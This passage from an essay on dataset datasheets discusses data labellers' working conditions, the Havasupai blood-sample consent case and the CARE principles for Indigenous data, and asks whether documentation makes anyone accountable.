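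More documentation can make things worse for workers. The Argentine company recorded who had made each mistake, including mistakes it corrected before the client noticed. Miceli and colleagues also warn that if the law only requires documents, companies may treat them as an administrative exercise. Their study was exploratory and centred on two companies, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it does show that a datasheet could be accurate and still leave out the person who made the most important decisions.

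### What data workers wanted to know

Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Documenting Data Production Processes*, for which they drew on 33 interviews and ran five workshops where workers helped redesign their companies' documents. By then, the Bulgarian company was sending most of its work to people in Syria through a partner organisation.

In one exercise, three university researchers who had ordered labels for thermal video of a harbour listed what they would need to know if they were the labellers. Their questions covered categories, difficult cases and precision. The real labellers then added questions about their pay and the ethical implications of the data, including harm to the people shown and to workers who have to watch disturbing material, which the researchers had missed.

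The Syrian workers split each client's payment equally, regardless of how much each had done, and had no say in how many people would share it. They wanted the documents to state each project's pay and purpose and to carry their comments back to the client. They also suggested asking clients for a written commitment not to use personal or sensitive data for harmful purposes. Their concern was realistic, since Miceli recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were labelling satellite images for drones.

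Workers in Argentina had a fixed salary and cared more about clients' expectations and quality standards, which affected their performance reviews. But managers attended all their workshops, and the company turned down a workers-only session, citing scheduling. The Syrian workers had one and spent much of it talking about pay. The Argentine workers might have raised other complaints without managers present.

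A true answer about pay can mislead. In 2019, the labellers earned Argentina's legal minimum wage, about $1.50 an hour, which left them below the poverty line. A datasheet could have correctly stated that "all labellers received at least the legal minimum wage", and many readers would have found that reassuring.

Miceli and colleagues argue that documenting pay and conditions could make them "explicit and, therefore, contestable". Documentation probably wouldn't help the workers contest their pay, since they already knew it was unfair and lacked the power to change it. It seems more likely to prompt clients to act. The university researchers hadn't thought about pay until the labellers raised it, and a client has more influence over a contractor than a labeller does.

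Some workers have since started producing the record themselves. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), members of the African Content Moderators Union worked with the organisation PersonalData.IO for seven months. They pooled what they knew about the companies in their industry, helped write a survey, and adjusted its wage brackets to local salaries. A record like this can contradict an employer's account, whereas a comments box in the employer's own datasheet probably wouldn't.

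### The Havasupai blood samples

Between 1990 and 1994, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon and had a very high rate of diabetes. According to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, about 100 of the tribe's 650 members gave blood, believing that they "might get a cure". In 2003, they discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes these subjects as highly taboo in Havasupai culture.

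The tribe sued in 2004. In 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members, according to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010). The settlement also included the return of the samples and funds for a clinic and a school, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*.

It is not entirely clear what the donors consented to. Defenders of the researchers point out that the university's ethics committee had approved genetic studies of diabetes "and other medical disorders", and the donors had signed consent forms. The lead researcher denied wrongdoing. The settlement did not establish what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, unrelated studies.

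If a datasheet for these samples had copied the approved purpose word for word, a careful reader could have objected to the migration study, because migration isn't a medical disorder. But schizophrenia is one, so the same reader might have concluded that the donors had agreed to that research. The datasheet would have quoted the purpose accurately but given the wrong impression of what the donors thought they were agreeing to.

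| Harm | How a datasheet might have helped | What else was necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of migration and inbreeding | By exposing the mismatch with the approved purpose | Someone with the power to refuse each new use |
| Study of schizophrenia | Very little, because the wording seemed to allow it | A narrower form, explained in terms the donors understood |
| Donors not finding out until 2003 | By listing every use in public, if the researchers kept the list up to date | A duty to inform the tribe |
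| Offence to the whole tribe, including people who gave no blood | By naming sensitive topics, if someone had asked the tribe | A say for the tribe as well as for each donor |

A datasheet might therefore have exposed some of the misuse sooner, but the people who controlled the samples would have written it and could have ignored it. Preventing the studies would have required consent rules and control over access. NIH's *Arizona State University Case*, a set of teaching slides, similarly notes that broad consent has limits, because some groups find particular topics sensitive and may need extra restrictions.

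According to *NAM*, a news report on the aftermath, the case discouraged cooperation with researchers across Native American communities, not only among the people who gave blood, and some tribes wanted to end cooperation altogether. The datasheet for a later genomic dataset might correctly report that few Native Americans took part, without indicating that earlier researchers had given them good reason to stay away.

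### The CARE principles

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous peoples' control over their data, published the CARE principles in 2019. They complement the FAIR principles, which don't cover who benefits from data or who has the right to decide how others use them. CARE stands for:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them, for example through better services or research into their own priorities.
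- **Authority to control:** they should have the power to govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination and benefits the community.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern throughout the life of the data, including in any future use.

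CARE differs from a datasheet mainly in that it concerns groups, whereas Gebru and colleagues ask whether "the individuals in question" consented. Even if all 100 Havasupai donors had been given a clear consent form and agreed to a study of inbreeding, its results would still have reflected on the 550 people who gave no blood.

A datasheet could include some of the information that CARE calls for. Its creators could name the community with authority over the data, state whether that community approved the project, describe what the community receives in return, and explain how to request permission for a new use. Under the Ethics principle, metadata should record the purpose of the data and any limits on later use. But the community also needs control over the data, for instance through a tribal committee that can refuse requests.

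CARE is easiest to apply when a community has a recognised government, as the Havasupai do. It is harder to apply to a national health database, which may include members of many Indigenous peoples who live far from their communities. Members may also disagree with their leaders about a study. CARE doesn't settle who should decide in these cases, and if a datasheet mentions only individual consent, readers may not realise that the question needed an answer.

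### Does disclosure make anyone responsible?

Defenders of datasheets can accept most of these criticisms and reply that nobody can be held responsible for a wrong that remains secret. Hutiri and colleagues similarly treat transparency as necessary for judging a dataset's ethics.

People can challenge how data were gathered or used without a datasheet. The Havasupai sued over the use of their blood samples without one, but they found out about that use roughly a decade after giving blood. Critics of Tiny Images could open the files and examine the pictures themselves. For a closed hospital dataset, a datasheet may be all that a patient, journalist or regulator has to start from. It also puts its authors' answers on record. If a hospital states that every patient consented and a patient can show otherwise, the hospital can't easily claim that it never considered consent.

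Even so, disclosure achieves little unless someone is willing and able to act on it. Stating in a datasheet that nobody consented doesn't compensate anyone or remove any records. In Boyd's experiment, many people worried about consent but hardly any planned to do anything about it. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, point out that neglect of privacy and bias has led creators to retract datasets, and that current remedies come after the fact. By then, other people may have copied the data and trained models on them.

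Creators also have little control over later users. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild rules out use in law enforcement, but a company could read that warning and sell its software to the police anyway. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston advises users to look for consent problems beyond those the creators list, because circumstances may have changed or a new use may raise new problems.

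The reply is strongest when a datasheet's answers have consequences. A journal could refuse a dataset whose creators left the consent question blank. A hospital's access committee could reject requests that don't fit the consent wording, using coded consent terms to speed up the simple cases. It could also require users to sign a contract ruling out the uses the datasheet lists as ones to avoid, and withdraw access from anyone who breaks it. Such a contract binds only the people who sign it, so the hospital would still need to keep the data where others can't copy them.
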